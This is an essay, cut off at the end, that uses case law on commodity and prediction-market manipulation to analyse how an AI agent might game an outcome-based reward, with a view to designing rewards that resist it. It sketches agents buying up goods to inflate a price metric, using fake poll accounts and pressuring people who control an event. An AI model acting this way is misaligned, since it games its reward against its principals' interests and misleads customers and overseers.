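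The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, reports in *Chicago Futures Market* (1990) that the CFTC asked Ferruzzi at least ten times between May 25 and July 11 to reduce its July position voluntarily. The exchange made at least six attempts of its own. On July 10 the exchange received a letter indicating that Ferruzzi would not cooperate. The next day the exchange's board ordered everyone with more than 3 million bushels of July futures to cut down to 1 million by July 20, when the contract expired. According to the Los Angeles Times' *July, August Soybean Futures Post Gains*, traders also had to be down to 3 million by July 18.

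Time's *Ferruzzi's Big Pot of Beans* reported that soybean futures fell 5% in a day. The drop may mean that Ferruzzi had been holding the price up, but forcing the largest holder to sell would also lower a price that nobody had manipulated. Some plaintiffs later argued that the order to sell had depressed the price of actual soybeans, according to a summary of their appeal on Leagle, a website that publishes court decisions.

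The exchange needed two-thirds of the voting board members to agree that there was an emergency, which under its rules could be almost anything that required immediate action. It did not have to prove intent or an artificial price. This let it issue the order quickly, but also gave a lot of power to people who might own the contracts in question. The exchange therefore excluded board members with personal positions in July soybeans, but not those whose firms had positions. The GAO concluded that excluding the second group too would not have changed the result.

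### Buyers who were not liable

The Fifth Circuit's *Volkart Brothers, Inc. v. Freeman* (1962) concerned a cotton merchant who held an even larger share of the contracts than Cargill. On October 15, 1957, the last day of trading in October cotton, sellers in New York and New Orleans still owed 13,400 bales. Volkart held the other side of 12,100 of them. Other buyers held 1,300, and people other than Volkart owned about 5,000 bales of certificated cotton, meaning cotton that inspectors had already approved for delivery. The sellers could therefore cover 6,300 bales without Volkart:

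13,400 − 1,300 − 5,000 = 7,100 bales

The Department of Agriculture, which regulated futures at the time, concluded that the sellers of those 7,100 bales had to pay Volkart's price unless they already had cotton going through inspection. It suspended Volkart for 15 days.

The court set the suspension aside. About 1.25 million bales of uncertificated cotton were in warehouses at the delivery ports, and the court thought sellers could have bought some and sent it for inspection before the last day. Some had done so, since 1,192 of the 5,100 bales delivered had not been certificated when the sellers tendered them. In the court's view, a rule that protected sellers who had made no preparations would turn the exchange into "a gambling institution". The court also held that profiting from a squeeze is manipulation only if the trader intentionally caused it.

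Volkart sold its contracts for $1,833,040, only $21,230 (about 1.2%) more than they were worth at the previous day's closing price.

*Indiana Farm Bureau*, the case with the footnote about illegitimate causes, involved an agricultural cooperative and the July 1973 corn contract in Chicago. Harrington reports that with 35 minutes of trading left, the cooperative held 61.8% of the long contracts and had asked for delivery of 2 million bushels. It then sold contracts for 500,000 bushels at a price that the administrative judge agreed was artificial. The judge nevertheless dismissed the charges in 1979. The cooperative owned only about 4.9% of the deliverable corn, and it had a commercial reason to take delivery because it had promised corn to its own customers, whom it did supply. The CFTC's 1982 opinion left the dismissal in place.

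### What separates the cases

| Case | Buyer's share of long contracts near the end | Goods the sellers could have used instead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Western | 60–75% | About half of Chicago's refrigerated eggs | Manipulation |
| Cargill | 62% | Almost none | Manipulation, but no penalty |
| Volkart | 90% | 1.25 million uncertificated bales, if they count | Not liable |
| Indiana Farm Bureau | 62% | About 95% of the deliverable corn | Not liable |

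The buyers who lost their cases had left sellers with too few other ways to settle their contracts, and had also done something they had little reason to do except to raise the price. Great Western bought up eggs while betting on a wider gap between December and January prices, and Cargill held out until the sellers had no time left. The cooperative, by contrast, had a use for its corn, and the court did not believe that Volkart had planned the shortage. Neither the size of the position nor an artificial price explains the results, since Volkart had the largest share and escaped liability, and the cooperative won even though the corn price was artificial.

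The courts disagree about whether exploiting a shortage that someone else caused counts as manipulation. In *Volkart*, the Fifth Circuit decided that it does not. The Eighth Circuit decided in a case against Cargill that it can, but the government suspended the penalties, partly because Cargill seemed to have relied on *Volkart*.

Harrington thinks *Volkart* was wrong. By the time the squeeze was obvious, a seller without cotton would have had to buy bales of uncertain grade and hope they passed inspection within five business days. On this view, cotton that sellers cannot practically use in time is not part of the supply, and deliberately exploiting a shortage is manipulation. The Fifth Circuit reasonably worried about encouraging people to sell cotton they had no plan to obtain. But that worry is about who deserves to bear the loss, and it doesn't show that the price on October 15 reflected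 the 1.25 million bales in the warehouses. The trainer of an AI agent needs to know what the price reflected.

### Deliverable supply

The deliverable supply decides most of these cases. The CFTC's *Economic Requirements Interpretative Statement* requires exchanges to show that a contract's terms will produce a supply that "reasonably can be expected to be available to short traders" and that buyers can sell on, in both cases at market value and through normal channels. For a wheat contract, this supply therefore includes only the wheat in the country that meets the contract's terms and that a seller could get in time without paying an inflated price.

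The Seventh Circuit had to decide whether to count eggs stored outside Chicago as part of the supply. The exchange allowed sellers to deliver them, but its $135 charge and about $180 in freight for each load of 18,000 dozen added about 1.75 cents a dozen. Only 141 of 3,304 deliveries between 1941 and 1947 came from out of town. Great Western wanted to include these eggs, which would have made its share of the supply look smaller. The court refused because delivering them made sense only if someone had already driven up the price of Chicago eggs. If we count goods that become available only at a cornered price, we will conclude that supply is plentiful in every corner.

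The same reasoning excludes goods that their owners have committed elsewhere. Suppose a mill in the opening example has already bought 4 million of the 12 million bushels and needs them next week. The wheat is in the right warehouse and of the right grade, but a seller could get it only by paying the mill enough to shut down or find other wheat. The deliverable supply is then 8 million bushels, which is 2 million fewer than the sellers owe, even before the buyer has purchased any physical wheat.

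The economist Thomas Hieronymus disagreed. Harrington reports that Hieronymus wanted to count committed goods because "everything is available at a price". That is true of nearly everything, but a corner works by raising that price, so the mill's willingness to sell at $9 does not protect against one.

It can be hard to find out which goods are committed. In *Indiana Farm Bureau*, the CFTC's enforcement lawyers argued that much of the corn was probably promised to exporters and that the cooperative must have known this. The judge counted the corn as available anyway, because the published figures did not show it as committed. This is fair to a trader accused of manipulation, who should be able to rely on public statistics. But someone designing a contract or a reward should estimate the available supply more cautiously, since committed corn is unavailable whether or not the public knows about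 the commitment.

### The equivalent for an AI reward

For an outcome-based reward, the equivalent of deliverable supply is the amount of evidence or activity that affects the outcome and that the agent cannot acquire or control. For a price, this is the goods and trades that other people will still provide at ordinary prices during the settlement window. For a product's rating, it is the reviews from customers whom the agent cannot pay or impersonate. If this amount is small compared with the agent's resources, the agent can decide the outcome.

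Suppose a publisher uses an agent to promote a board game. Shops sell the game at a fixed price, so the publisher rewards the agent on the average price of second-hand copies in the last week of the month, believing that people will pay more for a game they like. Almost all of these second-hand sales are on one website. That week the website lists 40 copies, ten each at $40, $45, $50 and $60. Ten customers want a copy, and each would pay up to $60. If the agent doesn't interfere, they buy the ten cheapest copies and the average price is $40.

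The agent uses its marketing budget to buy the 30 cheapest copies for $1,350. The customers now have to pay $60. Nobody likes the game any better, so the price increase meets the definition of an artificial outcome. The publisher might print thousands of extra copies because of the increase.

Excluding the agent's own purchases from the average is an obvious precaution, but it makes the distortion worse in this case. The average of all 40 sales is $48.75, while the average of the ten customers' purchases alone is $60. Those customers were independent and their purchases were real, but the agent had removed 30 copies from the supply they chose from, and excluding its trades from the average does not reverse that.

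The agent must also get rid of its copies. If it sells them the following month for $35 each, it loses $300. This will deter it only if the reward counts the loss, and the loss lowers the reward by more than the $20 price increase raises it. An agent with a large enough stake in the price will still buy the games.

The publisher could have noticed the problem in advance by comparing the agent's budget with the cost of buying up the market. If the website had listed 4,000 copies at $40, the agent would have needed nearly $160,000 to buy the cheap ones. Thousands of families may also own the game, and some would sell it for $60. But they would have to notice the price and list their copies before the week ended, so most of these copies are like Volkart's uncertificated cotton. They limit how long the agent can keep the price up but do little to protect this month's reward from manipulation.

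### Are there any sellers to squeeze?

One could object that this comparison leaves out the contracts that make a corner work, which oblige sellers of wheat to deliver or pay. Nobody is obliged to deliver a board game to the agent, and a customer who thinks $60 is too much can play something else.

This limits what the agent can do. If the ten customers would pay at most $48, the agent can raise the price to $45 by buying the ten cheapest copies, but if it buys the next ten as well, the remaining copies cost at least $50 and nobody buys one. A trader who has cornered wheat does not face this limit, because the sellers are obliged to settle. The objection also mostly rules out a pure squeeze, in which the buyer exploits a shortage by refusing to settle. An agent can do that only in a market where contracts oblige others to settle, as an agent rewarded on futures profits might.

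Great Western's profit had to come from sellers who were forced to pay it, but the agent does not need to take money from anyone. Its reward comes from the publisher, who has agreed to base it on one number and has no other to use if that one goes wrong. Controlling the goods is enough to move that number, as long as a few customers still buy.

Without short sellers, there is also one fewer source of warnings. Traders who are losing money in a corner have good reason to complain, and some who lost money in 1989 sued Ferruzzi. Regulators were also watching the July soybean contract from early June, more than a month before the emergency order. The publisher could cancel a month's reward just as quickly, but someone would first have to suspect that something was wrong, and the ten customers who each overpaid by $20 for a board game probably just think it has become popular.

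## Moving the settlement price

A corner works because the sellers have to deliver something they cannot get elsewhere. Cash settlement removes that pressure but does not stop manipulation. Kumar and Seppi (1990), in *Future Manipulation With "Cash Settlement"*, analysed a two-period model in which a trader with no special information takes a futures position, then trades the commodity itself to move the price that determines the payout. The trader profits on average.

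The second set of trades is normally uneconomic, meaning that it loses money on its own, but the gain on the futures covers the loss. *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* argues that this kind of manipulation depends less on market power than on a willingness to take such losses. Even a trader with a small share of a market can move a published price by trading at the right moment.

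### Electricity, gas and oil

In 1998 Avista Energy held privately negotiated options whose value depended on the price of electricity futures on the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX). The settlement value was the size-weighted average price of trades in the last two minutes of trading on the day the options expired. Few people traded these futures. According to the CFTC's *Order Making Findings and Imposing Remedial Sanctions as to Respondent Kristufek*, experienced traders thought an order for 25 or 30 contracts could move the price.

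On April 24 Avista stood to gain from a lower price. Robert Kristufek, one of its traders, told a floor broker to sell during the two minutes for as little as possible, and said afterwards that selling 70 contracts had lowered the price by about 60 cents. In May Avista sold 180 contracts the same way. By July its options gained from a higher price, so Kristufek ordered purchases. He said he wanted the price to "go to the moon", and told a clerk who reported a two-dollar rise that he had wanted more.

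These trades could have left Avista with a large position it did not want. It therefore made opposite trades first, either in futures, slowly over the preceding days, or in physical electricity, where the market was liquid enough to absorb the orders without a change in price. Avista could then lose a little on the trades in the window without also betting on the next day's price.

Anthony DiPlacido, a floor broker who traded for Avista, contested the charges. He argued that everyone in a market can affect the price, so the CFTC should have to prove that he controlled the market. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected this argument in *DiPlacido v. CFTC* (2009). Control may be a feature of a corner or squeeze, but other kinds of manipulation do not require it, and the CFTC still has to prove the other three elements of the liability test. DiPlacido's trades in the two minutes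 averaged 14% of a full day's volume. The CFTC (2009) reported that the court cut his fine from $1 million to $680,000 and upheld a 20-year trading ban.

The evidence that the price was artificial was simpler than in the soybean case. Witnesses testified that DiPlacido had "violated bids and offers", meaning he sold for less than someone was offering to pay or bought for more than someone was asking. A better price was available at that moment, so nobody had to estimate the true value of electricity. The CFTC could not use this argument against DRW, whose bids were the only ones in the window.

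Amaranth, a hedge fund, did something similar on a much larger scale in 2006. Its lead natural gas trader, Brian Hunter, held short positions in swaps that paid cash according to the final price of NYMEX gas futures. That price was the weighted average price of trades in the last thirty minutes before the futures expired. On the morning of February 24, Amaranth was short 1,729 of the expiring futures. It bought about 5,000, which left it with about 3,000 to sell during those thirty minutes. Hunter wrote to a colleague that the price needed "to get smashed on settle".

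The table gives the figures for three expiry days, taken from two Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) documents, the *Initial Decision* (2010) and the *Order Affirming Initial Decision and Ordering Payment of Civil Penalty* (2011). FERC regulates the physical gas trade.

| Expiry day | Futures sold in the window | Share of trading in the window | Short swaps | Price before the fall | Settlement value |
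|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 24 | 2,901 | 19.4% | 14,005 | $7.45 | $7.11 |
| March 29 | 1,300 | 15.0% | about 15,000 | $7.30 | $7.23 |
| April 26 | 2,600 | 14.4% | 16,902 | $7.27 | $7.20 |

Each contract covered 10,000 units of gas, so in February Amaranth gained $1.4 million on its swaps for every cent the settlement price fell and lost $290,000 for every cent its own selling price fell. In April, Hunter had his traders wait until the last eight minutes to sell. One witness explained that a seller might do this because there would be fewer buyers, and its sales would push the price down further.

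Other large traders sold futures on these days, and some held big swap positions, but the FERC judge found that nobody else combined the two on Amaranth's scale. The judge gave little weight to whether prices recovered afterwards. A rebound after the manipulator leaves is one of Pirrong's signs of a corner, but this contract stopped trading when the window closed, so there was no later price to check.

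FERC fined Hunter $30 million, but a federal appeals court overturned the fine in 2013 because only the CFTC has jurisdiction over futures trading, as Akin Gump's *Federal Court Rules FERC has no Authority to Police Natural Gas Futures* (2013) explains. The decision did not clear Hunter of manipulation. Amaranth paid $7.5 million to settle CFTC charges that it attempted manipulation in February and April, according to Risk.net's *Amaranth to pay $7.5 Million fine*.

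The trading firm Optiver used "trading at settlement" (TAS) contracts, in which the parties agree to trade at whatever the day's settlement price turns out to be, plus or minus a small difference. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* alleges that Optiver built up large TAS positions in crude oil, heating oil and gasoline in March 2007, then traded futures in the opposite direction near the close. Optiver allegedly made 20–30% of these futures trades in the few minutes before the two-minute settlement window and the rest inside it.

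Suppose, with invented prices, that Optiver has sold 1,000 TAS contracts of 1,000 barrels each. It buys 300 futures just before the window at $80.00 a barrel and 700 inside the window at an average of $80.22, which helps lift the settlement price to $80.20. Optiver receives $80.20 a barrel on all 1,000 contracts. It makes 20 cents a barrel on the early purchases, or $60,000, and loses 2 cents a barrel on the later ones, or $14,000. Christopher Dowson, who ran the trading, wrote in an email that the trades before the window made the profit, while the ones inside it forced the market and lost money.

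Dowson also described the scheme's limits in his recorded calls. He said the worst thing that could happen was "running out of power", when someone else's trades pushed the price back before the window closed. He was wary of crude oil because it was too liquid for him to move the price, and said the good money came from products in which only 300 or 400 futures normally traded in the two minutes. He thought 200 gasoline contracts was about the worst size to have, because it was big enough to be risky but too small to move the price.

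The CFTC alleged 19 attempts, five of them successful, and profits of over $1 million. The case ended in a consent order for $14 million and temporary trading bans for three officers, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders $14 Million in Fines and Disgorgement* (2012). In a similar case in 2024, the CFTC fined a Swiss energy trader $48 million for allegedly selling gasoline below the market price to benefit its short positions, as A&O Shearman's *CFTC Reaches $48 Million Settlement With Swiss Energy Trader* (2024) reports.

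### The VIX settlement

In all three cases, investigators had recordings or messages and knew the traders' positions. Manipulation is much harder to identify from market data alone, as a dispute about the VIX illustrates. The VIX is an index of how much investors expect American share prices to swing. Its operator, the exchange company Cboe, calculates it from the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. VIX futures settle in cash once a month. According to Bloomberg View's *VIX manipulation!?* (2017), traders submit bids and offers for the S&P 500 options, an auction matches them, and the resulting prices determine the settlement value.

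*Manipulation in the VIX?* (Griffin and Shams, 2018) found that trading in these options jumped at settlement. The jump occurred only in the out-of-the-money options (those that would pay nothing if they expired at current share prices) that are used to calculate the VIX. It was larger for options with more influence on the index. We would expect this pattern from someone trying to move the VIX as cheaply as possible.

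Cboe denied manipulation, and its chairman and president answered the concerns in an open letter, according to CAIA (2018). BloombergQuint's *Is the VIX Being Gamed?* reports that the exchange attributed the jumps to traders replacing their expiring VIX futures with options. This explanation fits the basic pattern, because a trader who wants to keep the same exposure would buy the options that make up the index, in proportion to their influence on it, at the moment the futures expire.

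Griffin and Shams considered two innocent explanations, hedging and coordinated trading for liquidity. They compared put and call options, looked at how many contracts were open around the settlement, and examined a similar European contract with a different settlement procedure. They judged the results inconsistent with both explanations. The European comparison is not decisive, because people replacing their futures have a particular reason to trade in the American auction, where they can buy the options at the same prices that settle the futures. A different procedure might remove both that reason and the opportunity to manipulate. The account records of the people who bought the options would be better evidence, since a manipulator would also hold VIX contracts that gained more than the options cost.

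### When the loss is worth taking

A simple model shows how large the outside position has to be. Suppose a trader's outside position gains q dollars for each dollar added to the settlement value. Buying x units of the commodity temporarily raises its price by kx, where k is larger in a thinner market. The trader pays the extra kx on every unit and later resells them all at the old price, so the trader loses kx² on the purchases.

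The settlement value may rise by less than the price the trader pays, because it also includes trades made at other times and by other people. Let w, the window weight, be the fraction of the increase that reaches it. The stake then gains qwkx, and the net gain is

qwkx − kx² = kx(qw − x)

The trader's net gain is positive if x is less than qw. It is greatest when x = qw/2, where it equals k(qw)²/4. With q = 1,000, w = 1 and k = 0.01, the trader buys 500 units and raises the price by $5. The stake gains $5,000 and the purchases lose $2,500, so the trader's net gain is $2,500.

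The best number of units to buy does not depend on k. In a market ten times as liquid, the trader would still buy 500 units but would make only $250. Liquidity therefore reduces the profit from manipulation but doesn't eliminate it. The stake matters more, because doubling it quadruples the profit. Duffie and Stein make a related point about LIBOR, a benchmark for the interest rates at which banks lend to each other. The market in contracts based on LIBOR was so large that a trader could hold a position big enough to profit from a distortion of about 0.01%.

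Liquidity becomes a real deterrent once manipulation has a fixed cost, such as fees. If the fixed cost is $1,000, the trader in the example needs a stake above 632 to profit, or above 2,000 in the market that is ten times as liquid.

The condition x < qw also gives a rough check on Amaranth. On February 24 it sold 2,901 futures against 14,005 swaps, so w had to be at least 2,901/14,005, or about 21%. This means the settlement value had to fall by at least 21 cents for each dollar that Amaranth's own selling price fell. Amaranth's sales made up 19.4% of the average, so they accounted for 19.4 cents of this even if nobody else's price changed. Other sellers' prices had to fall only slightly to make up the rest. The FERC judge concluded without the formula that the swap position had to be much larger than the futures position, because the seller bears the whole loss on its own sales while the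 average dilutes their effect.

### Averages and thresholds

Suppose the exchange in the example averages the price over ten separate windows, each with a weight of 0.1, and the price returns to normal between them. A trader who can act in only one window buys 50 units and makes $25, while a trader who can act in all ten buys 50 units in each and makes $250 in total. Both profits are far below the original $2,500.

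Averaging helps because the trader has to pay to move the price in each window. Raising a single price by $5 cost the trader $2,500, but raising all ten by $5 would cost $25,000 for the same gain of $5,000. With n windows, the greatest profit is kq²/(4n) for a trader who can act in all of them and kq²/(4n²) for a trader who can act in only one.

The protection disappears if the price stays up after the trader stops buying. One purchase before the first window would then raise all ten prices, and the trader would make $2,500 again. Dowson said on a call that the price tended to keep moving in the same direction after Optiver's trades. If so, spreading the settlement over a few more minutes would have achieved little. The windows need to be far enough apart for other traders to correct the price.

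Some contracts pay a fixed amount G if the settlement value reaches a certain level and nothing otherwise. To move a single price by d, the trader buys d/k units and loses d²/k. This is worth doing if d²/k is less than G, or

d < √(kG)

For G = $10,000 and k = 0.01, the trader can profitably move the price by up to $10. If the price is $2 short of the level, the trader can collect $10,000 at a cost of $400, but closing a $12 gap would cost more than the $10,000 it earns. Averaging over the ten windows reduces the limit to about $3.16 for a trader who can act in all of them and $1 for a trader who can act in only one.

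Avista's options in August 1998 were similar in that they gained value only if the settlement price rose above $45. The price was close to $45 that day, and one of Kristufek's colleagues asked him whether it could be pushed there. An AI agent that earns a bonus if a product's average rating reaches 4.5 stars has the same kind of incentive. A designer who checks for manipulation in an ordinary month, when the rating is 3.9, could easily miss it.

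### What the model leaves out

The cost of kx² depends on how the price responds to buying and selling. If reselling the units pushes the price below its old level by another kx, the cost doubles, and the trader in the first example buys only 250 units and makes $1,250. If the price climbs gradually during the purchases, the trader pays an average of kx/2 extra per unit, and the best purchase is 1,000 units, for a profit of $5,000. In both cases, buying more than a certain amount still reduces the profit.

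That point can disappear if the effect on the price is permanent. Suppose the price rises by k with each unit bought and falls by k with each unit sold. The trader then resells at the prices it paid, so manipulation costs nothing and a larger purchase is always better. In the simulated market of *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, a trade's permanent effect on the price was not proportional to its size, and a trader could profit from moving the price even without an outside stake.

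The model also has no risk and only one manipulator. In practice, the price may fall for unrelated reasons while the trader holds 500 unwanted units, which is why Avista hedged. Other traders may notice the buying and sell into it, and several manipulators may compete. Kumar and Seppi show that manipulators' profits fall to zero as their number grows, but their trading still affects the market's liquidity. Zhang (2019), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, finds that manipulation can leave all the traders worse off. So if many agents trade in the same market, low profits don't prove that they aren't manipulating the price.

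### Agents that do not pay for what they spend

A trader stops at qw/2 units because the trader pays for the purchases. An AI agent has no such stopping point if its reward depends on the settlement value and ignores what it spends. Its reward from manipulation is qwkx, which rises with every unit it buys, so it should keep buying until it runs out of money or there are no more units to buy.

Charging the agent for only part of the loss gives only limited protection. If the reward subtracts a fraction c of the loss, the best purchase is qw/(2c). With the original numbers and c = 0.1, the agent buys 5,000 units and raises the price by $50. Its reward is $50,000 for the higher price minus a charge of $25,000, so it looks successful even though its owner has lost $250,000.

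Charging the full loss brings the purchase back to 500 units, and charging ten times the loss would cut it to 50. However, the owner usually cannot tell in advance which spending is manipulation, and an agent charged ten times over for everything would also avoid useful spending. Reducing the stake is often better, which means making the measured outcome count for less relative to the cost of moving it. Scaling down the whole reward would not do this, because it would shrink the charge as well.

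An agent rewarded on its total trading profit has much the same reason to stop as a human trader, unless the owner scores it before it resells the units and values them at the inflated settlement price. The loss then does not appear in the accounts. Some losses never appear as spending. An agent that sends customers ten emails a day to raise this month's sales uses up their patience, which few companies record.

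### Choosing the formula

An exchange can make its settlement value harder to move by choosing a better formula. It could also return to physical delivery, but *Manipulation of Cash-Settled Futures Contracts* (Pirrong, 2001) shows that neither cash settlement nor delivery is always safer. For any cash-settled contract, one can design a delivery contract that is harder for a large buyer to corner, but that contract would be easier for a large seller to manipulate.

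*Robust benchmark design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2021) treats the settlement value as an estimate of fair market value, computed from the trades of people who may profit from distorting the estimate. If the administrator cannot detect or deter people who split their trades into smaller ones, the best unbiased weighted average is the volume-weighted average price, which weights each trade in proportion to its size.

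Splitting a purchase into smaller trades can distort an average price that ignores trade size. Suppose there are ten honest trades of 100 units each at $50, and a manipulator buys 100 units at $60 in a single trade. The average is $50.91, whether or not trades are weighted by size. If the manipulator instead splits the purchase into 100 one-unit trades, an average that counts every trade equally rises to $59.09, while the volume-weighted average stays at $50.91. An agent could similarly distort an average customer rating that counts every purchase equally by placing a hundred tiny orders and rating each one.

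The volume-weighted average can still be manipulated in the way this section describes, since NYMEX used it for the electricity, gas and oil contracts. With it, a manipulator has to trade a large quantity to have a large effect, which is a useful deterrent only if trading that much is expensive.

Hernando-Veciana (2025), in *Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation*, models a manipulator who faces two kinds of cost, one that grows with how far each price is moved and a fixed one for each price changed at all. Hernando-Veciana looks for the formula that makes it most expensive to move the settlement value to a given level. The best formula is the mean if only the first kind of cost matters, and the median (the middle price when they are ranked) if only the second does.

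Suppose eleven sources all report a price of $100 and a manipulator wants a settlement value of $110. First, let the cost of changing a price, in dollars, be the square of the change. The cheapest way to move the mean is to raise all eleven prices by $10, which costs 11 × 10² = $1,100. To move the median, the manipulator has to raise only six prices by $10, for $600. Now let any change to a price cost $100, whatever its size. The manipulator can move the mean by raising one price by $110, for $100, but still has to change six prices to move the median, for $600.

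Hernando-Veciana finds that a trimmed mean is best when both costs matter, at least if all the honest prices are the same. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest prices and averages the rest, and it should drop more prices as the fixed cost becomes more important. If some prices are harder to move than others, a mean should give the harder ones more weight, but the median needs no weights.

The model comes from automated lending on blockchains, where a program uses a price feed to value a borrower's collateral. A trader spent $10 million to inflate the price of a token, borrowed over $116 million against it from the lending platform Mango Markets, and defaulted. Hernando-Veciana argues that making a price change larger can cost almost nothing on a blockchain, partly because traders can borrow huge sums for an instant, while each change still requires a transaction fee. This would explain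 why some popular blockchain price feeds use the median.

An AI agent that does not pay for its spending is in a similar position, because it loses no more by moving a reading a long way than by moving it slightly. Its limit is the number of readings it can reach. If it controls one of eleven sensors, it can set their mean to any value, but it can move the median no further than the next reading in rank order. If it controls six, it can set the median to any value too.

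## Outcomes one actor can decide and reports one actor can falsify

Most of the traders described so far had to buy or sell heavily to move a price. A contract can also depend on something one person decides, such as whether to attend a meeting, and that person can determine the settlement value without trading any goods. Someone with no power over the event may still be able to falsify the report of it. Neither method requires market power, and an AI agent with an email account or access to a database could use both.

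### Betting on one's own conduct

Event contracts give people many opportunities to bet on outcomes they control. American exchanges listed about five new kinds of event contract a year from 2006 to 2020 and about 1,600 in 2025, according to a CFTC notice in the Federal Register (2026). In February 2026 the CFTC publicized the case of a political candidate who had traded on his own candidacy on the exchange Kalshi. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) explains that this violated Kalshi's rules, which forbid people from trading contracts whose outcome they can directly or indirectly influence. The CFTC noted that the trading might also have violated the federal ban on manipulative schemes. A candidate can ensure that he loses by withdrawing, though he can't make people vote for him.

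In July 2026 the CFTC settled its first case alleging manipulation in a prediction market. It found that George Santos, a former member of Congress, had traded on whether he would attend the February State of the Union address. Foley & Lardner's *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case* (2026) reports that he traded between February 12 and 25 while posting on social media about his plans. Randall's *CFTC warns prediction market exchanges on 'mention markets'* (2026) reports that the CFTC found the posts misleading and found that he meant them to move the contract's price. Santos did not admit wrongdoing, but he agreed to give up $17,569.98 in profits, pay a $17,500 penalty and stay off CFTC-registered exchanges for three years.

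Santos could have profited without changing his plans, because he knew them and could mislead other traders about them. An agent rewarded on trading profit could do the same. An agent rewarded only on whether the event happens would gain nothing from misleading people about it, unless their beliefs affected the event.

Akin's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* distinguishes having influence over an event from using it. A manipulation charge could reach traders who try to use their influence, while some exchanges prohibit people who have it from trading at all. The exchanges' approach is easier to enforce because nobody has to prove what the trader did with the influence, but it depends on controlling who trades. The Commodity Exchange Act's description of one class of events as "beyond the control of the parties" to the contract also depends on who the parties are. Santos's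 attendance was beyond the control of almost everyone who might have traded on it, and it came within a party's control only when he traded. An agent in training is always a party to its own reward, so its designer can't exclude it and has to examine whether it can control the event.

### Mention markets

On September 22, 2026, CFTC staff issued an advisory on "mention markets". Newsroom America's *CFTC Issues Staff Advisory on "Mention Market" Event Contracts* (2026) describes these as contracts on whether a person will say certain words, attend or appear at an event, or otherwise interact with someone. Staff will presume that such a contract is susceptible to manipulation, so an exchange that wants to list one has to show adequate safeguards. The advisory does not ban the contracts or create new legal duties.

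Randall contrasts contracts on outcomes one person can decide, such as whether a podcast host says a catchphrase, with those on interest rate decisions, elections and total sports scores, which no single person controls. The host's staff may have seen the script, and the exchange's surveillance will have trouble spotting trades based on it. Other people can also pressure or trick the host into saying the catchphrase, possibly without leaving any trace in the market.

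Staff will therefore ask whether the person has legal or professional duties that would deter manipulation, and whether others could manipulate the contract by pressuring that person. They will also ask whether the public can verify what happened, which is difficult for a private event, and whether the exchange has designed its surveillance and position limits for that contract.

The question about pressure matters most for AI agents, which rarely control important events directly but can write to the people who do. Suppose a trainer rewards an agent for correctly forecasting whether a company's chief executive will mention a certain product in a speech on Friday. The agent doesn't control the speech, but it may still get the product mentioned if it can send the speechwriter a plausible list of customer questions about it. A check of only the agent's permissions would miss this influence.

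### Determinative capacity

On March 12, 2026, CFTC staff asked exchanges to consider whether some sports contracts are especially open to manipulation. According to Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, the examples included contracts on injuries, on fights, and on outcomes that depend on one person or a small group, such as referees. InGame reports that staff thought contracts were less likely to be open to manipulation if they covered several players over a longer period of play. It adds that staff did not mention bets on one player's points or yards, which also seem to depend heavily on one person.

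The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a rule proposed in June, gives a more general explanation. The CFTC may prohibit event contracts that involve gaming, war, terrorism, assassination or unlawful activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest, and the proposal sets out how it would decide. For contracts on the overall result of a sporting event, the CFTC argued that the risk of manipulation is "bounded by the distribution of determinative capacity among participants and events". Determinative capacity is one participant's power to decide the settlement value by its own conduct. If many players contribute to a result over a whole game, no individual has this power, and a player who tries to change the result will probably play in an unusual way that others can notice.

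The CFTC described these views as preliminary and took comments until July 27. On December 4, 2026, it approved a final rule that takes effect 60 days after publication (Gayed, 2026, *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*). The final rule keeps a two-step review, so a contract involving one of the listed activities is not automatically banned. This review is separate from the requirement that exchanges list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. The reasons discussed here are those the CFTC gave in June.

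The proposal looked favourably on contracts that settle on final scores, winning margins and statistics for a team or player. These outcomes usually reflect a long period of play, and traders can learn something useful about them in advance. By contrast, one player or coach can determine the outcome of a single play, such as the type of pitch a baseball player throws next. Other traders have little insight into that outcome, and a contract on it might influence what the player does.

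Referees' calls raise the same concern because a few people decide them. Referees make these calls quickly, under pressure and with little immediate accountability, and a bettor could approach them. The CFTC also worried that players might commit more fouls if people could bet on fouls. It cited a National Basketball Association referee who pleaded guilty after using inside information in a betting scheme.

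For injuries, the main concern was that a contract might encourage someone to hurt an athlete. Settlement would also probably depend on a medical diagnosis, which is confidential and, in the CFTC's view, not objective enough. Determinative capacity explains less here, because any one of dozens of opponents could injure a player with a reckless tackle. Having many participants is therefore reassuring only if they would have to act together to cause the outcome.

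Low determinative capacity also doesn't make an outcome worth using as a reward. Nobody can control a fair roulette wheel, but the CFTC would probably reject contracts on one because their prices would contain no information. A reward based on the wheel would be equally hard to manipulate, but an agent could learn nothing from it.

### How many participants are enough?

The proposal gives no formula for determinative capacity. A simple measure would be the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities of the event that a participant can bring about while everyone else behaves as usual. A podcast host can make the probability of saying a word almost 1 or almost 0, so the host's capacity is close to 1.

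In a vote, one person decides the result only if the others are tied. Suppose an agent is rewarded if a majority of voters in an online poll prefer its design, and each of the other voters is equally likely to vote either way. If the agent controls one vote out of 11, the chance that the other ten split evenly, and so that its vote decides the result, is 252/1,024, or about 25%. That chance falls to about 8% with 101 voters and about 2.5% with 1,001, so having roughly a hundred times as many voters reduces it only to about a tenth.

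An agent with 30 fake accounts among the 1,001, or 3% of the votes, does far better. It decides the result whenever its votes can cover the gap between the two sides, which happens about 66% of the time. But if each of the other voters has a 60% chance of preferring the design, even 30 votes make practically no difference. The designer therefore needs to know how close the result is likely to be, as well as how many people take part.

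Designers can also easily miscount participants. A thousand copies of the same language model may all make the same choice in the same situation, even if they never communicate. A designer who counts them as a thousand independent judges will greatly underestimate the harm if that choice is bad.

### One player's statistics

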